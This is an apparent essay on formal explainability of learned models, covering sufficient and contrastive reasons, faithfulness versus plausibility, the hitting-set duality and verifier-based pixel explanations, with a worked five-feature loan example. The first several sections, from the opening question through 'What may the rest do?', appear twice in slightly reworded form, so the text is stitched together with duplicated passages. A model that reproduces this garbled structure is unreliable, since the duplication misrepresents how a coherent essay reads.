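# Can a handful of stated reasons faithfully capture why a learned model decided?

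## What would it mean for a few reasons to explain a decision?

A learned model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a brain scan, into an output, such as "approve" or "bleeding". It uses a rule that a computer fitted to examples, not one that a person wrote. In a neural network, the rule consists of millions of numbers or far more, and seeing them all would not help an applicant understand why a loan was refused. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that looks for explanations people can use. Often the explanation is a short list of features. A feature is one piece of the input that can vary on its own, such as a pixel, a word or a field on the application form.

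Short lists of reasons can look alike but make different claims. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers. The editor might tell an author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor might instead say that the system rejects every paper with more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. Or the editor might say that the journal accepts one in twenty of the papers that cite none of its own articles. The first answer gives a change that would reverse the decision, the second gives facts that guarantee it, and the third gives only odds. The first two cannot both be true of the same paper, as a small example will show.

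### Faithful and plausible

People judge explanations by whether they make sense, which is a poor guide to whether they are true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation can have legal consequences.

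Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work either, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

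An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", changing a single pixel near the edge of the image changed the model's answer. The program that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, and the model had come to depend on them, though few people would cite such pixels to explain why a 6 looks fake.

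The problem is more acute for language models, which can write out reasons for their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 paper on these self-explanations, argues that training on human ratings of answers could reduce faithfulness, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure it. Researchers still lack an agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models.

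Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will therefore fail to match the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which models and which inputs. This seems right about explanations that stand in for a whole reasoning process. But a list of reasons can omit nearly everything about a model and still make one claim that is exactly true, if whoever gives the list says precisely what the claim is.

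### Five features and a threshold

A claim that a few reasons explain a model could be about a single output, such as one patient's diagnosis, or about the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard terms, calling the first a local explanation and the second a global explanation. A lender's refusal letter gives a local explanation, while its published description of its criteria gives a global one.

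For example, a model small enough to check by hand might score an applicant on five favourable features, each present or absent. A has a weight of 3, B and C have weights of 2 each, and D and E have weights of 1 each. The model approves if the weights of the features present add up to at least 4. One applicant has all five features, for a total of 9, so the model approves.

Which features were enough? Write $x$ for the applicant's actual input, $f(x)$ for the model's decision, and $S$ for some set of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definition: $S$ is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if

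$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z.$$

The expression in brackets stands for a mixed input that takes its values for the features in $S$ from the real applicant and all its other values from $z$. So the definition fixes the features in $S$, lets the others take any values, and requires the same decision every time. A and B together are a sufficient reason here because their combined weight is 5, and no combination of values for the other features can change the decision.

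By this definition the whole application is a sufficient reason too, a perfectly true and useless one. Hence the interest in *irreducible* reasons, from which no feature can be dropped. (The literature says "subset-minimal".) The approval has seven irreducible sufficient reasons:

AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BDE, CDE.

The first five are also the *shortest* sufficient reasons, or "cardinally minimal" ones: no sufficient reason has fewer features. BDE is irreducible, since dropping any of its members leaves a weight of 3 or less, but it is not shortest. The difference matters in practice because a simple procedure for finding irreducible reasons can miss the shortest ones. The procedure starts from the full application and removes features one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient. If it removes A and then B, it stops at CDE. If it starts with E and works backward, it stops at AB. Both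 answers are correct, but CDE has one more feature than AB.

The other kind of reason concerns change. $S$ is a *contrastive reason* if changing features in $S$, with the rest held as they are, can change the decision:

$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some possible input } z.$$

In the example, changing a feature means taking it away, and the approval survives until at least 6 of the 9 points are gone. There are six irreducible contrastive reasons:

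ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, BCDE.

None of them is a pair. Without A and B, which a letter might give as the reasons for approval, C, D and E still add up to 4. The same is true if any other two features are removed. So two features are enough to secure the approval, but no single feature is necessary for it. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a feature as necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and they prove that this happens exactly when the feature is a contrastive reason by itself.

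Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, would allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single irreducible sufficient reason. (They call such reasons simply "sufficient reasons", since their definition includes irreducibility.) In their college-admissions example, Greg passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam and the earlier application would be enough to get him in, and so would the exam and the work experience. We can therefore say that he needed the exam, and give either pair as *a* reason, but not say that he got in because of one pair. By the same standard, "approved because of A and B" is wrong about the five-feature applicant, even though A and B were enough.

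A contrastive reason identifies features that can be changed to flip a decision, but not which new values would flip it. On/off features hide this complication because each can change in only one way. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) considers a rejected applicant with a low test score and medium grades who failed both the essay and the interview. "Medium grades and failed essay" is an irreducible contrastive reason for the rejection. Passing the essay and having high grades would flip the decision, but passing the essay and having low grades would not.

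Both definitions mention only inputs and outputs, so under them two models that give the same output for every input have the same reasons, however differently they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that identical predictions mean identical reasoning among the assumptions behind current tests of faithfulness, but they don't take a position on whether it is sound. The assumption does no harm to an applicant who wants to know what would have happened with another input. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the network works inside.

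A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible applicant. In the example, that set must include all five features, because even E, one of the two with the lowest weight, decides the outcome for an applicant who otherwise has only A. So a lender could truthfully give one applicant the list "A and B", but would be wrong to publish it as a description of the model. Bassan and colleagues show in the same 2024 paper that a model has exactly one irreducible global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many irreducible sufficient reasons.

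### How the two kinds of reason fit together

In the two lists above, every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. For example, BCDE shares B with AB, C with AC, D with AD and E with AE, and it also overlaps with the other three sufficient reasons.

Every contrastive reason must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If a contrastive reason and a sufficient reason had no feature in common, one could reverse the decision by changing the contrastive features while leaving all the sufficient features in place. But the sufficient features guarantee that the decision won't change, so this is impossible.

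Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every irreducible contrastive reason is sufficient. The features outside the set cannot contain a whole contrastive reason, so changing them cannot alter the decision. Mathematicians call a set that shares an element with every set in a collection a *hitting set*. A hitting set is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. The irreducible sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the irreducible contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faulty devices.

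The journal's two answers contradict each other. If length and type size were enough to reject the paper, then any revision that reverses the rejection must alter the length or type size. "Improve the motivation and delete two formulas" does neither, unless deleting the formulas shortens the paper to ten pages. An author who received both answers could tell that one was false without seeing the model.

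The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a milder consequence: a feature belongs to some irreducible sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some irreducible contrastive one. Both notions therefore identify the same features as having a bearing on a decision, but they group those features differently.

The duality covers only what Ignatiev and colleagues call basic contrastive reasons, those that change the decision, no matter to what. With just two outcomes, that is the only kind. But if a lender can approve, refuse or refer a case to a human, the theorem does not cover the separate collection of changes that would turn a refusal specifically into an approval.

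The example is also unrepresentative in that its contrastive reasons are mostly longer than its sufficient ones. Ignatiev and colleagues enumerated both kinds for tree-based models on six public datasets and found that contrastive reasons tended to be smaller and often consisted of a single feature. The applicant with all five features has 5 points to spare. Someone with only A and D scores exactly 4, and for that person AD is the only irreducible sufficient reason, while A and D are each contrastive reasons alone. The list "A and D" is a sufficient reason for both applicants, but the two features were necessary only for the second.

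### What may the rest do?

So far, "whatever the other features are" has meant any combination of their values. That is one of several possible readings, and the same list of reasons can pass under one and fail under another. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the readings into three kinds.

The method that takes the least computation is to set the remaining features to a *baseline*, a fixed stand-in for "absent" such as zeros. For language models that learned by filling in blanks, the blank itself, called a mask token, is a natural baseline. The result depends on which baseline the analyst picks. With "feature absent" as the baseline, the approval example keeps its seven reasons, because absence is the worst value a feature can have in that model. But suppose the baseline is a typical applicant, who has only A. D, one of the lightest features, now counts as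 a complete reason on its own, because the baseline supplies the 3 points from A. A, the heaviest feature, fails the test on its own and drops out of the reasons, because it adds nothing to what the baseline already has.

One can instead draw the remaining features at random. $S$ is a *δ-sufficient reason* if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta.$$

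If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, then holding A alone preserves the approval in 15 cases out of 16, so A by itself is a δ-sufficient reason for any δ up to about 0.94. The distribution $\mathcal D$ matters as much here as the baseline did before. If everyone who has E also has A, then holding E alone preserves the approval with probability 1, even though E contributes only one point. This result depends on the applicants at least as much as on the model.

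Drawing each feature separately, ignoring how features occur together, would avoid this, but the test would then include people who do not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old pensioner. Bassan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that such mixed inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output on them can be misleading about whether a set is sufficient. Covert and colleagues catalogued 26 explanation methods by how they "remove" a feature. Some set it to zero, some blur it, some draw random values, and some use separately trained models. They argue for drawing the missing features conditionally on the ones held fixed, as the formula above does, because only that respects the axioms of probability. But this brings back the problem with E. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the question is about the model alone or about the model among its actual users, and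 I doubt that a better formula would remove the choice.

The strictest option requires the decision to hold for *any value within a range* that the remaining features might take. Safety-critical uses call for this version, since a single overlooked exception could cause an accident. For images, the range is usually a small neighbourhood of the original, so every pixel outside $S$ may change as long as the total change stays within a limit. A narrow range makes sufficiency easy to achieve. If we consider only applicants who differ from ours in at most two of the five features, all of them are approved, so the shortest sufficient reason is the empty list.

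## What would it mean for a few reasons to explain a decision?

A learned model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a brain scan, into an output, such as "approve" or "bleeding", using a rule that a computer fitted to examples. In a neural network, the rule consists of millions of numbers or more, and reading them would not tell a rejected applicant why they were refused. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that looks for explanations people can use. These explanations are often short lists of features. A feature is one piece of the input that can vary on its own, such as a pixel, a word or a field on the application form.

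Short lists of reasons that look alike can make quite different claims. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal that lets a machine reject papers. The editor might tell an author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor might say that the system rejects every paper with more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. A third answer could be that the journal accepts one in twenty of the papers that cite none of its own articles. The first answer names a change that would reverse the decision, the second names facts that guarantee it, and the third gives only the odds. The first two cannot both be true of the same paper, as a small example will show.

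### Faithful and plausible

People judge explanations by whether they make sense, which is a poor guide to whether they are true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it.

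Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful also fails, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

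An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", changing a single pixel near the edge of the image changed the model's answer. The program that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had come to depend on them. Hardly anyone would cite those pixels to explain why a 6 looks fake.

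The problem is more acute for language models, which can write out reasons for their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human ratings of answers could work against faithful self-explanations, and that researchers had no agreed way to measure faithfulness, which is still true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem. It explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models.

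Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will therefore disagree with the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and which inputs. This seems right for explanations meant to represent a whole reasoning process. But a list of reasons can leave out nearly everything about a model and still make one claim that is exactly true, if whoever gives the list says precisely what the claim is.

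### Five features and a threshold

A claim that a few reasons explain a model needs to specify whether it concerns one decision or the model's overall behaviour. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of a single output, such as one patient's diagnosis, and "global" for an explanation of the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A lender's refusal letter is a local explanation, and its published description of its criteria is a global one.

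This example uses a model small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are five favourable features of an applicant, A to E, each present or absent. A has a weight of 3, B and C have weights of 2, and D and E have weights of 1. The model approves an applicant if the weights of the features present add up to at least 4. The applicant here has all five, for a total of 9, so the model approves.

Which features were enough? Write $x$ for the applicant's actual input, $f(x)$ for the model's decision, and $S$ for some set of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definition: $S$ is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if

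$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z.$$

The expression in brackets is a mixed input that takes the real applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the values in $z$ for all the others. The definition requires the decision to stay the same for every possible $z$. A and B together are a sufficient reason here because their combined weight is 5, which no combination of values for the other features can outweigh.

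By this definition the whole application is a sufficient reason too, a perfectly true and useless one. Hence the interest in *irreducible* reasons, which stop being reasons as soon as they lose any feature. (The literature says "subset-minimal".) The approval has seven irreducible sufficient reasons:

AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BDE, CDE.

The first five are also the *shortest* sufficient reasons ("cardinally minimal"), meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. BDE is irreducible, because any two of its features have a combined weight of at most 3, but it is not one of the shortest. The difference matters in practice because a simple procedure can miss the shortest reasons. The procedure starts from the full application and removes features one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient. If it removes A and then B, it stops at CDE. If it starts from the other end, it stops at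 AB. Both answers are correct, but CDE is one feature longer.

The other kind of reason concerns change. $S$ is a *contrastive reason* if changing features in $S$, while the rest stay as they are, can change the decision:

$$f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some possible input } z.$$

In the example, changing a feature means taking it away, and the approval survives until at least 6 of the 9 points are gone. There are six irreducible contrastive reasons:

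ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, BCDE.

No pair appears among them. Without A and B, which a letter might give as the reasons for approval, C, D and E still add up to 4. The approval also survives the removal of any other pair. Two features therefore secure the approval, but no single feature is necessary for it. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a feature as necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and they prove that this happens exactly when the feature is a contrastive reason by itself.

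Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, would use "because" only when a decision has a single irreducible sufficient reason (which they call simply a "sufficient reason"). In their college-admissions example, Greg passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam plus either of the other two would get him in. We can therefore say that he needed the exam, and give either pair as *a* reason, but we can't say that he got in because of one pair. By the same standard, it is wrong to say that the five-feature applicant was "approved because of A and B", even though A and B were enough.

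A contrastive reason identifies a set of features that can be changed to flip a decision, but when a feature has more than two values, it doesn't specify which change works. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a rejected applicant with a low test score and medium grades who failed both the essay and the interview. "Medium grades and failed essay" is an irreducible contrastive reason for the rejection. Passing the essay and having high grades would flip the decision, but passing the essay and having low grades would not.

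Both definitions mention only inputs and outputs, so two models that give the same output for every input have the same reasons, however differently they compute it. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that identical predictions mean identical reasoning as one of the assumptions behind current tests of faithfulness, but they do not judge whether it is sound. The assumption does no harm for an applicant who wants to know what would have happened with another input, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the network works inside.

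A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible applicant. In the example, that takes all five features. Even E, one of the two features with the least weight, decides the outcome for an applicant who otherwise has only A. So a lender could truthfully give one applicant the list "A and B", but would be wrong to publish it as a description of the model. Bassan and colleagues show in the same 2024 paper that a model has exactly one irreducible global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many irreducible sufficient reasons.

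### How the two kinds of reason fit together

In the two lists above, every contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. For example, BCDE shares B with AB, C with AC, D with AD and E with AE, and it also overlaps with the other three sufficient reasons.

Every contrastive reason must share at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If the two had no feature in common, one could reverse the decision by changing only the contrastive features. The sufficient features would then all keep their values, which guarantees that the decision does not change, and this is a contradiction.

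Conversely, any set of features that shares at least one feature with every irreducible contrastive reason is sufficient. The features outside the set cannot contain a whole contrastive reason, so no change to them can alter the decision. Mathematicians call a set that shares an element with every set in a collection a *hitting set* of that collection. The irreducible sufficient reasons are exactly the irreducible hitting sets of the irreducible contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020, building on a result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis.

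An author who received the journal's first two answers could therefore tell, without seeing the model, that at least one was false. If length and type size were enough to reject the paper, then any change that reverses the rejection must fix one of them. Improving the motivation and deleting two formulas fixes neither, unless deleting the formulas brings the paper down to ten pages.

According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some irreducible sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some irreducible contrastive reason. The two kinds of reason therefore identify the same features as relevant to a decision but group them differently.

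The duality covers only what Ignatiev and colleagues call basic contrastive reasons, those that change the decision to any other outcome. When there are only two outcomes, every contrastive reason is of this kind. But if a lender can approve, refuse or refer a case to a human, the changes that would turn a refusal specifically into an approval are a different collection, which the theorem does not cover.

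The example is also unrepresentative in that its contrastive reasons are generally longer than its sufficient ones. Ignatiev and colleagues enumerated both kinds for tree-based models on six public datasets and found that contrastive reasons tended to be shorter, often consisting of a single feature. The applicant with all five features has 5 points to spare, but someone with only A and D scores exactly 4. For that second applicant, AD is the only irreducible sufficient reason, and A and D are each contrastive reasons alone. The list "A and D" is a true sufficient reason for both applicants, but the two features were necessary only for the second.

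### What may the rest do?

So far, "whatever the other features are" has meant any combination of their values. There are other choices, and whether a list of reasons passes can depend on which one is used. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort these choices into three kinds.

The simplest option is to set the remaining features to a *baseline*, a fixed stand-in for "absent" such as zeros. For language models that learned by filling in blanks, the blank, called a mask token, is a natural baseline. The choice of baseline affects which reasons pass the test. With "feature absent" as the baseline, the approval example keeps its seven reasons, because absence is the worst value a feature can have in that model. But if the baseline is a typical applicant who has only A, then D, one of the lightest features, passes the test alone because the baseline supplies the 3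 points from A. A alone fails, even though it is the heaviest feature, because it adds nothing to what the baseline already has.

One can instead draw the remaining features at random. $S$ is a *δ-sufficient reason* if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta.$$

If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, then holding only A fixed preserves the approval in 15 cases out of 16, so A is a δ-sufficient reason for any δ up to about 0.94. The distribution $\mathcal D$ matters as much here as the baseline did before. Suppose everyone who has E also has A. Then holding only E fixed preserves the approval with probability 1, even though E contributes a single point, and this result depends on the applicants at least as much as on the model.

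Drawing each feature separately, ignoring how features occur together, would avoid this, but the test would then include people who do not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old pensioner. Bassan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that mixed inputs may be unlike anything the model met in training, so its output on them can mislead about whether a set is sufficient. Covert and colleagues catalogued 26 explanation methods by how they "remove" a feature, and found that they used zeros, blurring, random draws and even separately trained models. They argue for drawing the missing features conditionally on the fixed ones, as the formula above does, because only that is consistent with the axioms of probability. But this also brings back the problem with E. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the question is about the model alone or about the model among its actual users, and a better formula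 would probably not remove the need to choose between them.

The strictest option allows the remaining features to take *any value within a range*. Safety-critical uses need this version because a single overlooked exception could cause an accident. For images, the range is often a small neighbourhood of the original, so the pixels outside $S$ may change as long as the whole image stays within a set distance of it. A narrow range makes sufficiency easy to achieve. If the range contains only applicants who differ from the original in at most two of the five features, the model approves them all, so the shortest sufficient reason is the empty list.

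### Enough, needed or most important

Someone who gives only a list of reasons for a model's decision may be claiming that those features were enough to produce it, that they were needed for it, or that they mattered most.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, regard sufficiency and necessity as the building blocks of all successful explanations, and measure each as a probability. Sufficiency is the share of cases with the listed features that have the outcome. Necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that have the listed features. In the example, the model approves 21 of the 32 possible applicants. It approves all 8 who have both A and B, so the pair's sufficiency is 100 per cent. The pair's necessity is 8 in 21, or 38 per cent, because the other 13 approved applicants lack A, B or both. It takes all seven irreducible reasons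 to cover every approval.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by changing it alone and counting how often the output changes. For the applicant with all five features, every feature scores zero even though the approval depended on them, because each has substitutes that mask its contribution.

A list of reasons can be both sufficient and necessary if it is allowed to grow. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that a small sufficient set may omit important features, and proposes searching for small sets that do well on both sufficiency and necessity, with an adjustable weight on each. In the approval example, features A, B and D together are enough for approval, and removing all three ends it.

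The claim that the listed features mattered most is different, because it is also about the features left off the list. B and C together are a sufficient reason, but a list of just those two omits A, the feature with the most weight. There is also no settled measure of which features matter most. B outranks D by weight, but they tie if we count the irreducible sufficient reasons each belongs to, which is three for both. Attribution methods give every feature a score intended to settle such rankings. Watson and colleagues show that the best-known score, the Shapley value, is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of a random set of other features. Ranking features by this average does not guarantee that the top ones are sufficient. For example, A ranks first by weight and by membership in either kind of reason, but A alone leaves the applicant one point short.

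## How short can a sufficient reason be, and how many are there?

Two of the five features were enough to secure the approval in the example above. The length of the shortest sufficient reason depends on the function the model computes. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants who meet all twenty of its conditions, a function computer scientists call AND. If an applicant fails the income test, that one fact is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because nothing else on the form can make up for it. A sufficient reason for an approval must include all twenty conditions, because failing any one of them would have led to a refusal.

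Parity is the extreme case. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in its input is odd, so changing any single feature changes the answer. A sufficient reason must therefore fix every feature, so the only one for any input is the entire input.

A sufficient reason must include every feature that could flip the decision by itself, so the number of such features is a lower limit on its length. Even the shortest sufficient reason can be longer than this limit. For example, the applicant with all five features has no feature that could flip the decision by itself, but still needs a list of two. Some models also have an upper limit. If seven questions about single features always settle the output, as in a decision tree seven levels deep, the features in those questions form a sufficient reason, so no decision needs a reason longer than seven features.

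What about a typical function? Imagine filling in the output for every possible input by tossing a coin. With 20 on/off features, a list of 17 leaves three free, which makes eight possible inputs. The seven other than the actual one all match its output with probability 1/128. There are 1,140 lists of 17 features, so about nine of them are sufficient on average. A list of 16 needs 15 matches, and the average number of sufficient lists falls to 0.15. In general, with $n$ features of which $k$ are free, the expected number of sufficient sets is

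$$\binom{n}{k}\, 2^{\,1-2^k}.$$

If a coin toss decided each output of a function with 100 features, fewer than 4 inputs in 100 would have a sufficient reason of 95 features or fewer. So almost all functions have no short reasons. Training doesn't set outputs at random, and if a trained network has short reasons, they come from regularities in what it has learned, and their length has to be measured.

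### Dropping features one at a time

When features are continuous, nobody can try every input to check that a decision holds whatever the other features are, so researchers use a *verifier*. This program takes a network and a range of inputs and either proves that the decision stays the same throughout the range or finds an exception. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) built one from standard optimisation software in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They rewrote the network as a set of linear constraints with an on/off switch for each neuron, then added constraints that fix the chosen features and require a different decision. If no input meets all the constraints, the fixed features are sufficient.

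Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, work through a network with two inputs and two output scores. The first input can range from 0 to 0.7, and the second from 0.2 to 0.5. When the inputs are 0.7 and 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network picks the first class. If the first input stays at 0.7 and the second varies over its full range, simple interval arithmetic puts the first score between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second score between 0.4 and 1.0. The first score is always higher, so the reason for picking the first class doesn't need to include the second input.

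Freeing the first input instead gives ranges of 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These ranges overlap, but the scores may never take the overlapping values together, so an exact solver has to check whether the decision can change. Here the two scores tie when the first input is 0 and the second is 0.2, so the first input has to stay, and it is a sufficient reason by itself.

Deletion, the procedure that found CDE in the approval example, runs this check once for each feature. In that example, 24 of the 120 possible orders end with three features when two would be enough. These are the orders in which the first two features are A and either B or C.

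The order can matter more on real networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran deletion on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. The reasons averaged 153 pixels when the program started with the pixels that affected the output least, 176 when it ordered them by attribution score, and 231 when it took them in the order they appear in the image. Choosing a good order therefore requires knowing which features matter. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this is circular, because the explanation was supposed to reveal which features matter.

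### Hundreds of pixels

The FAME method avoids choosing an order in advance. For each pixel, it computes a limit on how far changes to that pixel could push the network towards another class. It then drops as many pixels together as it can while their combined effect stays too small to change the decision. It has to consider the combined effect because two pixels can each be harmless alone but flip the decision together. An older program, VeriX+, then uses an exact verifier to test the remaining pixels.

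Boumazouza and colleagues tried this on digits and road signs, using a fully connected network and a convolutional network for each. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, while a convolutional network scans the image for local patterns. The table gives the average number of pixels in a reason.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | FAME, then VeriX+ | VeriX+ alone |
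|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 224 | 280 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 114 | 160 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 333 | 313 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 322 | 338 |

For digits, that is 29 per cent of the image on the first network and 14 per cent on the second. The averages exclude images on which no permitted change would flip the decision. The shortest sufficient reason for those images is the empty list, so including them would have lowered the averages without adding information about the network.

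None of these numbers is a proven minimum, because both programs aim for reasons that are irreducible, not necessarily the shortest. On the fully connected road-sign network, VeriX+ found shorter reasons without FAME's help. Some of these images could have a much shorter reason that neither program found.

A pixel is also a very small unit. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the pixels along the edges of the arrow on one road sign were sufficient, and the explanation left out the arrow's interior. A person could describe that reason in five words, "the edges of the arrow". But the proof covers those pixels at those values, and it doesn't apply to another image that fits the same description.

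The lengths also depend heavily on how much the free pixels may change. A set of features that preserves the decision throughout a wide range also preserves it throughout any narrower range inside the wide one. Every sufficient reason for the wide range is therefore sufficient for the narrow range too, and widening the range can only keep the shortest length the same or raise it. Bassan and colleagues measured the effect on their digit network. With changes of up to 0.007 per pixel, the average reason had 59 pixels. At 0.010 it had 153, and at 0.012 it had 219. (Deletion doesn't have to obey this rule in every single case. A wider range can force it to keep a strong feature that it tried early, and with that feature in place it may be able to drop many weaker ones.)

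In their 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues let the free pixels take any value. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Even so, the average irreducible reason took up 64 per cent of the image, or about 500 pixels. The later experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but how many pixels are enough clearly depends on the range of values allowed for the free pixels.

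Some popular methods return much shorter lists because they don't prove that the listed features are sufficient. Anchors and SIS both look for a small set of features that is enough for the decision, but they judge this from a sample of altered inputs. Bassan and colleagues ran them on 100 images from each of three collections and checked the results with a verifier. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the road signs and 3 per cent of the small photographs. For SIS, the figures were 22, 6 and 0 per cent.

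Most of the lists failed even though this test let the other pixels change by at most 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photographs. Anchors doesn't claim to rule out every exception, so a rare one doesn't contradict its claim. But anyone who took the highlighted pixels as a guarantee would have been wrong at least three times in four. Anchors was much faster than the verified method, taking about half a second per digit instead of two minutes.

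### Tables and text

Decisions about loans or patients look more promising, because the input has fewer features and each one means more. In an invented example from *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026), an applicant with a good loan history and employment will be approved regardless of income and age. The example doesn't show how often real networks behave this way.

The 2018 experiments covered twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, again letting the free features take any value. On average, an irreducible reason contained 60.5 per cent of the features. The best case was a dataset of votes in the US House of Representatives, where the network predicts a member's party from 16 votes and the shortest reasons averaged about 3.5 votes. On a dataset for identifying types of glass, the shortest reasons averaged 7.7 of 9 features.

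Variation within a dataset was just as large. On the "australian" credit dataset, one feature was enough for some applicants, while others needed all 14. In nine of the twelve datasets, at least one decision had no sufficient reason shorter than the entire input. These networks were very small, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, so the problem of long reasons isn't limited to large networks.

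In that study, the shortest reasons were only slightly shorter than the irreducible ones. On the nine datasets where the program finished both searches in time, the average length fell from 58 to 53 per cent of the features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs, so one can rank the features by how much each could lower the total, as one can rank A to E by weight. Dropping the weakest features first provably gives a shortest reason.

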